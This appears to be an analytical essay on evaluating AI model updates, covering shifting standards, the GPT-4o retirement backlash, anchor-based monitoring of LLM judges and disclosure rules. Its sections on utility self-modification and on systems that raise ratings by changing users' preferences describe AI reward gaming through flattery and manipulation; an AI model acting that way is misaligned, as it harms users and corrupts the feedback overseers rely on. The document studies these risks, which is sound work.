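The best argument for using the old standard comes from work on agents that can rewrite their own goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when such an agent would want to do so. A utility function gives each possible course of events a score. If *uₖ* is the function the agent has at step *k*, *hₖ* is everything that has happened by then and γ is a discount for later steps, the agent might try to maximise

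u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + …

An agent that maximises this sum does best by replacing its utility function with one that gives everything the top score. It then has no reason to do anything useful, because every action scores the same. This incentive disappears if the agent scores every future step with its present function, *u₁*, and also foresees that a changed function would change its later actions. Replacing *u₁* would then lead to actions that score badly under *u₁*, so the agent has no reason to do it.

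Everitt and colleagues show that both conditions matter. An agent that uses its present function but overlooks how a rewrite would affect its later actions has no reason to avoid the rewrite, and may change its goals by accident. A developer makes a similar mistake if it treats revising its written standard as only editing a document, even though it will train the next model on the result.

Judging an update by the old standard therefore prevents a developer from making it look good by lowering the standard. But the mathematics starts from the present function, whatever it is, so it protects a bad one as well as a good one. Where FrontierMath's stored answer to a problem was wrong, an update that learned to solve the problem would gain nothing under the old marking, and one that gave the stored answer would gain a point. A defender of the rule can reply that the old standard was the right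 answer, and the stored answer only a faulty record of it. That reply works when a revision corrects an error, but not when the old aim was too narrow. A standard written for a chatbot that only talks may have no rule against deleting a user's files, so it can't be used to penalise a new version that deletes them.

Using the new standard avoids these problems. It includes what the developer has learned since the old standard was written, including criteria that nobody could have written before seeing the outputs. If the old system is still available, every system can be scored on the same terms. People choosing a model mostly want to know how the candidates do by their current standard.

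The danger is that the developer can choose the standard after seeing the results. In the invented example, the update scores higher whenever completeness has less than 7/12 (about 58 per cent) of the weight. A developer who knew the two component scores could set the weight at 55 per cent, call it a modest adjustment and announce an improvement. In the extreme case, it could drop every quality on which the new version does worse, which is the same trick as adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score.

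Requiring an update to pass under both the old and new standards prevents anyone from getting it approved just by loosening the new one. It also gives supporters and opponents of the revision a result they can both accept. In the invented example, the update scores 2 points lower on the old measure and 1 point higher on the new one, so it fails.

The drawback is that an update can be rejected for failing any one standard, even a faulty one. Suppose the old test stored a wrong answer to a problem, and the old version of the model happened to give that answer. If an update's only effect is that the model now solves the problem correctly, the update is an improvement, but it is rejected because it scores lower on the old test.

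Requiring both also doesn't prevent a slow slide over several revisions. In this invented example, a developer releases versions A, B and C and revises its standard each time.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First standard | 70 | 71 | 60 |
| Second standard | 70 | 75 | 76 |
| Third standard | Not scored | 70 | 80 |

The move from A to B passes under both the first and second standards, and the move from B to C passes under both the second and third. Yet C is 10 points worse than A by the first standard. The old-standard rule has the same weakness if "old" means the standard in force just before each update. To notice the decline, the developer has to keep scoring new versions on the first standard long after replacing it.

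It is better to choose how to compare systems according to the reason for the revision than to apply any one of the three rules every time. If the revision corrected an error, the comparison should use the corrected measure, with the old systems re-scored on it. If it clarified the wording, the new wording is a fair basis for choosing between two systems, but breaking it is poor evidence that the old system misbehaved, since its developer could reasonably have read the old wording differently. If it changed the target, a single verdict hides the choice the developer made. Readers can decide whether the trade was good if they learn that replies became 5 points less complete and 7 points briefer, but not if they learn only of a gain of 6.

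## When users' preferences change with the product

Users' own standards can change too. If a chatbot's ratings rise or fall after an update, the responses may have changed, different people may be rating them, users may be reacting to the novelty of the new version or the loss of the old one, or using the product may have changed what they want. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the ratings over the following weeks.

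| Reason | Ratings over the following weeks | If the old version comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The responses changed | Jump when users get the update, then stay level | Return to the old level |
| Different people are rating | The average moves as people join or leave, but each person's ratings stay level | The average stays put until the old users return |
| Novelty or loss | Jump or drop, then drift back; people new to the product show no reaction | Relief, which also fades |
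| Use changed what people want | Move slowly, and most among heavy users | People rate the old version differently than they used to |

A change in who is rating is easy to overlook. Suppose 80 users rate a chatbot 7 out of 10 and 20 users rate it 2, for an average of 6. If the 20 cancel their subscriptions, the average rises to 7, although no response got better and no one changed their rating.

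Ratings can also drop after an update and then recover, either because users' sense of loss fades or because their preferences change. Offering the old version again helps to tell which happened. Users who have only got over the shock will still choose it, while those whose preferences have changed will stay with the new one.

### The replacement of GPT‑4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT‑4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT‑4o for work or similar tasks, and 27 per cent described a personal attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning to prompt GPT‑4o and building their work around it, while others wrote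 that they had lost a friend.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to make demands about users' rights (27.7 per cent against 14.9 per cent), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Restoring the choice should end complaints about losing it, even if GPT‑5's responses stay the same.

OpenAI restored GPT‑4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT‑5 "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the company's claim that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!"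 had started appearing in responses.

In little more than a week, OpenAI removed the old model, brought it back for some users and changed the tone of the new one. If users were calmer by September, it could be because of any of these changes or because they had got used to GPT‑5.

In November OpenAI released GPT‑5.1, with warmer responses and more personality settings. The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT* quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, as saying that some users want direct, neutral responses and others want empathy and conversation. If so, a warmer default will raise some users' ratings and lower others', and the average rating will depend on how many users from each group give ratings.

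Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to classify Reddit posts as positive, neutral or negative before and after each release. After GPT‑5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT‑5.1, mainly because people complained less about GPT‑5 rather than because they were enthusiastic about GPT‑5.1. The period before GPT‑5.1 included much of the backlash, so sentiment could have improved as the anger faded, even without a new release. The study also compares fairly long periods, which can hide reactions that last only a few weeks.

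DeepSeek's R1 model is a clear example of a changed audience. After its release, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, but the number of posts about a single DeepSeek model also grew from 119 to 2,253. If the earlier posters had kept writing at the same rate, they would have written about 5 per cent of the later posts. Many of the new complaints came from people who couldn't get access or kept seeing errors. The negative share could therefore have risen even if no earlier user changed their opinion.

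### The retirement of GPT‑4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had previously restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It also said that GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 included improvements based on that feedback, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

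The 0.1 per cent figure understates how many people preferred GPT‑4o, because most users couldn't select it. If one user in twenty pays, for example, and only paying users have a choice, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who could choose. Even 2 per cent is small, which could mean that GPT‑5.2 was better, that people had come to like its style, that GPT‑4o's admirers had left, or that few people bothered to switch, since people tend to keep the default model.

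Protest posts give almost the opposite impression. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked in August and again, at a higher level, around the model's retirement in February, when few people were still using it. The 6,270 accounts involved averaged nearly ten posts each, and about 11 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were about the campaign itself. They show how strongly some people felt and how well they organised, but not how many ChatGPT users agreed.

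Wu also classified the reasons people gave for keeping GPT‑4o. Among posts that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 31 per cent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its responses. Of the posts about style or quality, 42 per cent also mentioned trust or the relationship. Many users evidently didn't separate how good the responses were from what the model had come to mean to them.

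*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest can be read as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. But Kirgis and colleagues found much more sycophancy and other harmful behaviour in GPT‑4o than in GPT‑5, so people who missed being agreed with were reacting to a real change in the responses.

The evidence for changed responses and for a reaction to loss is therefore good, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the change in opinion. None of the three studies of Reddit and X posts followed a fixed group of users, so they can't show how much of that change came from different people posting. No one measured what GPT‑4o's users wanted before they started using it, so we can't tell whether the model changed their preferences or attracted people who already had them.

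### Reactions to updates in 2026

By March 2026 some users were complaining that ChatGPT reassured them too much. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had been telling people to "take a breath" when they only wanted information. Some said they felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 3 March OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant, which it said "reduces the cringe".

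Users asked for more warmth in August and seemed to want less seven months later, but this doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. OpenAI altered the default tone at least four times in between, and the two sets of complaints may have come from different people. Someone can also want a friendly reply without wanting to be calmed down. If the most irritated users cancelled before the update, the average rating would have risen even without the new tone.

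In November 2026 OpenAI began combining ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs so that users could ask questions and get tasks done in one place (Mangalam, 2026, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*). It started with a small group of Pro subscribers. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes one of them as saying that casual chat had become a series of offers and option menus. The reporter struggled to find anyone who had the new version and liked it.

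The merge also changed ChatGPT's usage limits. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026) reports that chats and work tasks now share a limit, although the Instant model remains unlimited. A trial user's low rating could therefore be about the responses, the limit or the loss of a familiar setup. Other critics hadn't yet received the merged version and were reacting to the prospect of it. A few days is too short for the new version to have changed what people want, but years of using the old Chat mode may have shaped what they expect. The wider rollout planned for December will bring in people who use ChatGPT differently from the Pro subscribers in the trial, so reactions may change even if the product doesn't.

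### How a system can gain by changing preferences

Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens if the system's own actions can change them. In their model, a person's state at each step, θ, includes everything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world. In simplified form, a system that maximises the ratings people give at the time is maximising

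R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

where *a₁* is the first action and *R(a₁; θ₁)* is how the person rates it in their state at that moment. Because θ₂ depends partly on *a₁*, the system can raise the total either by doing what the person wants or by changing what they want.

Suppose a user tries a chatbot for two months. At first they rate candid replies 7 and flattering replies 5. A month of candid replies leaves their taste unchanged, but after a month of flattery they rate flattering replies 10 and candid ones 4. (These numbers are invented.)

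| Replies in both months | First month | Second month | Total of ratings given | Total by the user's starting taste | Total by the user's final taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Flattering | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Flattery gets the higher total, 15 against 14, even though the user initially preferred candour. Switching styles halfway would do worse than either plan, with a total of 12 or 9. Training that rewards the total will favour flattery even if nobody designs the system to change the user's taste.

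A one-month test would have favoured candour, by 7 to 5. In general, if influencing someone costs *c* points in the first period and gains *g* points in every later one, it pays over *n* periods when

(n − 1)g > c

Here *c* is 2 and *g* is 3, so influence produces a net gain from the second month. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, exposing him matches that total after two steps and exceeds it from the third.

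Longer tests can also reveal harm that short ones miss. Clickbait, for example, gets attention today but makes people trust the recommendations less later. Weighting long-term satisfaction heavily, as OpenAI has promised to do, would penalise flattery that users come to resent but reward flattery that they come to like.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and find faults in all of them. Using people's final preferences gives a system the most freedom to influence them. Using their starting preferences avoids the problem in the two-month example, but it can hold people to views they have given up for good reasons. It can also encourage unwelcome changes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would keep pushing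 him to write.

Another option is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system, but this rules out helping them develop better than they would have alone. The most cautious of the eight options accepts a plan only if it rates at least as highly as the system doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could end up with. If candid replies are the baseline in the two-month example, flattery fails this test because it scores 10 under the starting taste, while candid replies score 14. In many cases, though, no action passes, so the system can do nothing.

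These examples prove that the problem can arise, but not that it has arisen in ChatGPT. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues were too short to test whether months of flattery change what people want.

### Comparing lives under different tastes

Economists met a similar problem when measuring the cost of living. A cost-of-living index is supposed to show how much more money people need to be as well off as before. In a 1968 essay on taste and quality change, Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell argued that if tastes have changed, it makes no sense to compare a person's satisfaction then with their satisfaction now. They said the old and new prices can still be compared using one fixed set of tastes, and they argued for using current tastes.

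Suppose someone used to drink only tea and now drinks only coffee. Tea has gone up from £1.00 to £1.50 a cup, while coffee has stayed at £2.00. The cost of living has risen by 50 per cent if we measure it by their old taste, but not at all if we measure it by their new one.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. The user's rating rose from 7 for candid replies to 10 for flattering ones, but the replies didn't improve by 3 points under either taste. By the user's original taste, the flattering replies were 2 points worse than the candid ones, and by the new taste they were 6 points better. Using today's taste is reasonable in the drinks example because the price of tea didn't change people's taste. When the product itself changed their taste, using today's taste favours whatever the product led them to like.

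Preferences can also adapt to a lack of options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster doubted that satisfying such a preference benefits someone as much as satisfying an ordinary one, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them. Some former GPT‑4o users may have come to prefer GPT‑5.2 only because they could no longer use GPT‑4o. Others may have tried GPT‑5.2 and found that it helped them more, but both groups would give it the same high rating.

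Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) addresses decisions that will change what a person values. It proposes taking a weighted average of the values of the person's past, present and future selves. Applied loosely to the two-month example, with weight *w* on the final taste, flattery scores 10 + 10*w* and candour scores 14, so flattery scores higher if *w* is above 0.4. Averaging makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weight. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same before and after the change, although the user may only have started giving more extreme ratings.

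### Learning, influence and paternalism

The numbers in the two-month example could also come from a student with a good teacher. The student might initially rate easy exercises 7 and hard ones 5, then, after a month of hard exercises, rate the hard ones 10 and the easy ones 4. Most people would call this learning. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their own examples can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. Ratings alone therefore aren't enough to tell learning from unwelcome influence.

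Evidence about how a preference changed can help show whether the change was for the better. If a student can now solve problems they couldn't solve before, their new preference rests on an ability they gained, which a test can confirm. It also counts in favour of a change if the person still endorses it after learning how it came about and trying the alternative again. A preference for flattery does badly by this standard if flattery works only while people mistake it for an honest opinion. However, the influence that changed someone's preference may also be why they endorse the change, so their approval isn't enough on its own.

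GPT‑4o's users had probably changed in both ways. A writer who had learned which prompts produced useful drafts had a good reason to prefer GPT‑4o, because that skill might not transfer to GPT‑5. A user who relied on the model for reassurance is a harder case. They may have found support they had always needed, or come to need it because the model kept offering it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That could happen, but a company that wanted to retire the model anyway would also find this explanation convenient.

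Developers who discount such preferences can be accused of paternalism. One user quoted by Lai compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. All preferences have causes, including those people had before they used ChatGPT, and developers are badly placed to decide which ones are genuine. Their own interests could easily bias them. A company might dismiss attachment to an expensive old model as unhealthy, but accept growing fondness for its replacement as proof that the product has improved.

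The objection is stronger against taking options away from people for their own good than against doubting what a rating proves. A developer can let people choose a flattering style without citing their growing taste for it as evidence that the style is better. It should be equally cautious about citing the preferences of people who have grown used to the new version. Keeping the choice open also has drawbacks. OpenAI said that retiring older models lets it focus on the ones most people use. If it retires a model for that reason, it can say so without claiming that the people who preferred the model were wrong.

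## How to test whether an update is an improvement

A new version can score higher than the old one because it is better, or because the judge, the questions, the raters or the users' tastes have changed. No single comparison rules out all the other explanations, so a tester has to eliminate them one at a time.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version, the old questions and the old judge | Ordinary variation, or easier questions |
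| Score both versions' responses with both judges | A more generous judge |
| Re-score fixed responses that people have already scored | A judge that changed without notice, or a correction mistaken for generosity |
| Use evidence that played no part in training | Training to the test |
| Hide which version wrote each response | Raters' expectations |
| Keep some users on the old version for longer | Novelty, or a change in who is rating |
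| Follow up on what happened to users | Responses that people like but that don't help them |

### A worked case

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot that helps people apply for a home-repair grant. It updates the chatbot and its automated judge at the same time, then announces that the average score has risen from 70 to 78 out of 100. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

The developer has kept the old version, the old judge and the 500 test questions. As a null test, it asks the old version the same questions several more times. The average score stays within 1 point of 70, so ordinary variation can't explain a gain of 8. The developer then cross-scores the responses.

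| | Old responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 70 | 73 |
| New judge | 74 | 78 |

The update raised the score by 3 points with the old judge and by 4 with the new one. The other 4 or 5 points of the announced gain come from the change of judge.

Those points could still be deserved if the old judge was too strict. To check, the developer uses an anchor set of 200 old responses that housing specialists scored a year ago, with an average of 69. The old judge gave them an average of 70 both then and now, so it probably hasn't changed. The new judge gives them 74, which is further from the specialists' scores, so it is more generous rather than more accurate. The anchors all came from the old version, so the specialists also score a sample of the new version's responses. The old judge again scores about 1 point too high. This suggests that its error is similar for both versions,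 so its estimate of 3 points is the better one.

But the developer used the 500 questions to choose between training runs, so the new version may do unusually well on them. The developer therefore collects 500 new questions that users asked after training ended. On these, the old judge gives the old version 69 and the new one 71, so the gain shrinks to 2 points. If the old judge had also supplied the reward signal, the developer would have needed a different judge too.

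Next, specialists compare the two versions' replies to 400 of the fresh questions. One group knows which reply is new and prefers it in 64 per cent of pairs. Another group sees the same pairs unlabelled and in random order, and prefers the new reply in 56 per cent, or 224 of 400. If specialists had no preference between the versions, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. The new version is still ahead, although half of its lead came from the label. (Length and formatting can also give a version away, so removing the label doesn't always make a comparison blind.)

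The developer then randomly assigns 10,000 users to each version and keeps them there for three months instead of the usual week. In the first week, users rate the new version 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. By the eighth week, the lead has fallen to 0.1. Among people who joined during the trial and had never seen the old version, the lead is only 0.1 from the start, so most of the early enthusiasm probably came from novelty.

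At the end of the three months, the developer checks how many people have received a grant. Of the 10,000 people using each version, 4,100 received one with the old version and 3,800 with the new, a drop of 3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.4). The six earlier steps favoured the update, but this result reverses that conclusion.

The developer calculates the success rate over everyone it assigned to each version, including people who never applied. If it counted only applicants, an update that encouraged more people with doubtful claims to apply would seem harmful, because a larger share of applications would fail. Splitting the users by type of work shows where a loss came from.

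| | Share of users | Got a grant with the old version | Got a grant with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 41.25% | 42.5% |
| All users | 100% | 41% | 38% |

The new version gives shorter replies and leaves out a tax form that only self-employed applicants need. Few people mention in their question that they are self-employed, so neither the judges nor the specialists noticed the form was missing. Users didn't notice either, because the replies were clear and the refusal arrived weeks later. The small gain for everyone else could be chance. The sensible response is to put the form back and repeat the trial, since the rest of the update may be worth keeping.

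A developer that runs this many tests can also stop at whichever one it likes. To prevent that, it has to decide beforehand which result will determine whether the update is an improvement. For this chatbot, that result would be grants received, because people use it to get grants.

The final step is the slowest. At the pace of OpenAI's updates in 2026, a three-month trial of one update would have overlapped with several others. A developer could save long trials for large updates, or keep one group of users on an old version through several updates. With the second option, the developer could measure the updates' combined effect but couldn't tell which of them helped. Some users would also go without real improvements for months.

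### Detecting a changed judge with anchors

The grant developer knew that it had replaced its judge. But a company that uses another provider's model as its judge may see its chatbot's scores fall and not know whether the chatbot or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* presents a monitor for this problem that re-scores an anchor set at regular intervals while the judge scores new responses.

An anchor's response and human score never change, so only the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the human scores. Changes in the chatbot's quality don't affect this gap.

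The gap still varies by chance, because each re-scoring uses a randomly chosen anchor. The usual way to monitor it is a rolling test. Each time a new score arrives, the test compares recent gaps with the original average and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. Each check has a small chance of a false alarm, so over hundreds of checks at least one false alarm becomes likely.

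The new monitor instead treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here *g* is the latest gap and *q* the average gap at the start, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor must set λ, the size of the bet, before the new score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* averages *q*, so the bet neither gains nor loses on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and has no advantage has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. The monitor makes ten such bets, one for each direction of change on each of five rubrics, and raises an alarm if any stake reaches 100. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10 per cent, even if someone checks after every score.

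Suppose a stricter judge lowers every gap by 0.06 and λ is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.06, and the stake passes 100 after 80 anchors. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every five new responses, the alarm comes after about 400 responses. (Real gaps vary, so the stake would rise less smoothly.)

A second alarm sounds when the scores of new responses drop. If only that alarm sounds, the monitor attributes the change to the chatbot. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of responses afterwards, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new responses, which can set off the second alarm before the judge has re-scored enough anchors.

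The study simulated streams of 1,200 responses, using existing datasets of chatbot replies and of summaries that people had scored. It tested two real changes to a Gemini judge, a switch to another version and a stricter scoring prompt, each made after the first 300 responses.

| Result | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms with an unchanged judge, rolling test | 75% | 67% |
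| False alarms with an unchanged judge, new monitor | 3% | 3% |
| Version change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 |

These results used 200 anchors, and those for the stricter prompt also used a waiting period of 300 responses. With a wait of 50 responses, the monitor wrongly attributed the effect of the stricter prompt to the chatbot in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot replies, compared with 10 when the wait was 300. With 50 anchors that the judge re-scored a quarter as often, the monitor detected the version change in 4 of 60 runs.

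The monitor never attributed the judge's version change to the chatbot, partly because the new version was more lenient and raised scores, while the second alarm reacts only to a fall. The stricter prompt is the harder test, but half of its 120 runs also included a real drop in the chatbot's quality. "Judge" counts as the right answer for those runs too, because the second alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. A team that stopped investigating at that point would miss the real drop, so it also needs to re-score old and new responses with one judge.

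When only the chatbot got worse, the monitor correctly identified it as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot replies and 56 of 60 on summaries. The monitor setup cost roughly two thirds as much as having the strong judge score every response. A version that cost about a fifth as much missed most of the real drops in quality.

The anchor alarm also doesn't show whether the judge got worse, because a judge that moved closer to the human scores would set it off too.

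### Equating in exams and AI tests

Exam boards use anchors in a similar way to make scores from different versions of an exam comparable, which is called equating. Suppose a spring class averages 60 on one version and an autumn class averages 66 on another. Both versions include the same 20 anchor questions, and both classes get 14 of them right on average. The classes are about equally able, so the autumn version is probably 6 points easier, and the board can subtract 6 from the autumn scores. If the autumn class had also done better on the anchor questions, at least part of the 6 points would reflect ability.

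*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two versions of a test can be linked by questions that appear in both or by people who take both. Someone evaluating AI models can keep some old questions in the new test or run the same models on both tests. The second method is more practical with models than with students, since few students could sit every version of an exam, while a model can answer every question as long as it remains available.

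A link between two versions of a test can be too imprecise to use if it is based on only a few models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined seven systems that METR had tested on both its original set of tasks and the larger set from January 2026. Costa estimates that a system with twice another's time horizon on the old set would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.6. The ratio would have stayed at 2 if the new set had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, so a single conversion factor would probably distort comparisons between strong and weak systems.

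Costa calculates that detecting a departure half as large would take about 31 systems instead of seven, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Choosing systems from across the range of old scores would make the link more precise, because it is hard to tell from seven models that all score near 70 how to convert a score of 30.

Equating also requires the two tests to measure the same thing. If the target has changed, someone has to score the old responses again.

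### Where anchors fail

Anchors reflect the standard people used when they scored them. If the grant office starts to accept applications without a builder's quote, a judge that stops requiring one will be correct, but its scores will differ from the old human scores and set off the alarm. *Who Drifted* recommends having people rescore the anchors from time to time. If the developer replaces all the human scores at once, though, it can no longer compare new results with earlier ones. To keep them comparable, it can use the old and new scores side by side for a while or replace part of the set at a time.

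Anchors can also leak into the judge's training data. A judge that has learned the human scores for 200 anchors can reproduce them perfectly and still misjudge other responses. The chatbot replies in the study come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset made for training reward models. They were suitable for an experiment, but a developer monitoring a live product needs private anchors and needs to keep them out of the data it uses to improve its judge. It is tempting to include them because responses with careful human scores are good training material.

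Even private anchors become less useful as the product changes. If they all date from before the chatbot could read documents, they can't show how the judge treats replies about documents. An average over the whole set can also hide a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming.

A second measure helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of responses. Both are wrong on 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but on 5.5 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the grant case, two judges and a group of specialists all favoured the new version because they read the same replies without knowing who was self-employed. A third judge would probably have agreed with them. The grant records showed the loss because they didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the replies.

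### Who can run the tests

A developer can carry out all seven steps, because it has the old version, the training records and the users. A company that builds a product on the model can do most of them, including randomly assigning its customers to two snapshots while both are available, but it usually can't find out which questions the developer used in training. People who use the chatbot through its website can only compare new replies with ones they saved.

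Outsiders also depend on what the provider discloses. Abraham and Bucknall rated nine providers on 29 questions, such as whether a provider keeps a record of changes and repeats its safety tests after an update. One researcher scored the providers using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and another checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23. The scores measure public disclosure, so a provider could test its updates thoroughly in private and still score badly.

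Seven of the nine providers publish numerical results from safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that they are using the model that was tested. In its report on GPT‑5, OpenAI calls the tested models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but it doesn't say which of them its API offers as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic comes closest, because it names the fixed snapshot it evaluated, but customers still have to trust that their requests go to the same model, with the same instructions and filters.

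Providers could identify model versions more reliably. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the code can later confirm that they are using the same version. Doing this for a large chatbot would be harder because its answers also depend on prompts, filters and routing that the provider may want to keep secret.

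Terms of service can also deter outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting it, but that count depends on a broad reading of the terms. Only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses about competing products that a provider could apply to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

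The time available for testing varies too. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, and that no contract guarantees a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months, but each gave only three months' notice for the model of theirs that Facchini tested. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. A customer who began a three-month trial on the day of the announcement would finish on the day the old version shut down.

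### Update gates and disclosure triggers

A company that depends on someone else's model can use an update gate, a group of tests that a new version has to pass before the company adopts it. Chishti and colleagues propose separate requirements for different risks. For a programming assistant, the company might require that more than 95 per cent of the database code works, every data file has the right format and no code fails a security check. A version that does badly in one category then fails the gate even if its average score is high. If the new version fails, the company can rewrite its prompts, switch to another model or stay on the old one.

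Strict limits also block good updates. If a gate requires a perfect result on 200 checks, an unchanged system that passes each check 99.9 per cent of the time will fail the gate 18 per cent of the time. Rerunning failed checks would show which failures were due to chance, but each rerun adds cost and delay. Chishti and colleagues chose their limits by intuition and consider how to set them an open problem. Their trial used only 25 prompts, so it shows how a gate might work but not whether it would save a company money. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, a company can't keep using it even when the new one fails the gate.

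Abraham and Bucknall would put more of the burden on providers, with three triggers.

| Trigger | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| A measurable shift in responses to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| A change to prompts, filters, search, routing, tools or reasoning limits | Record it publicly within a set time |

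The last of these would have covered OpenAI's deliberate cuts to GPT‑5.2's thinking time in January 2026, but not the accidental one, because OpenAI couldn't have reported a change it didn't know about.

Providers would face more testing, paperwork and outside scrutiny, and lose some freedom to make small changes quickly. A full evaluation before release could delay an urgent repair, but a public record needn't, because the provider can write it afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may learn to keep their results steady on the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving trusted outsiders private ones, which reduces the problem but makes results harder to compare over time. To protect those outsiders, they propose a legal safe harbour for non-commercial testers who publish their methods and notify the provider.

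Facchini proposes that every response include a record of the model that produced it, and that a change of model require a new audit. Such a record would have revealed Google's replacement of gemini-3.7-flash in October 2026. It might not reveal a change in how a provider runs the same model. In Facchini's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 favoured founders from elite universities by 0.71 standard deviations in September and 0.88 in October, though the API reported the same model name both times. Facchini ran only one repeat, so can't tell whether Anthropic changed something or the model varies that much anyway.
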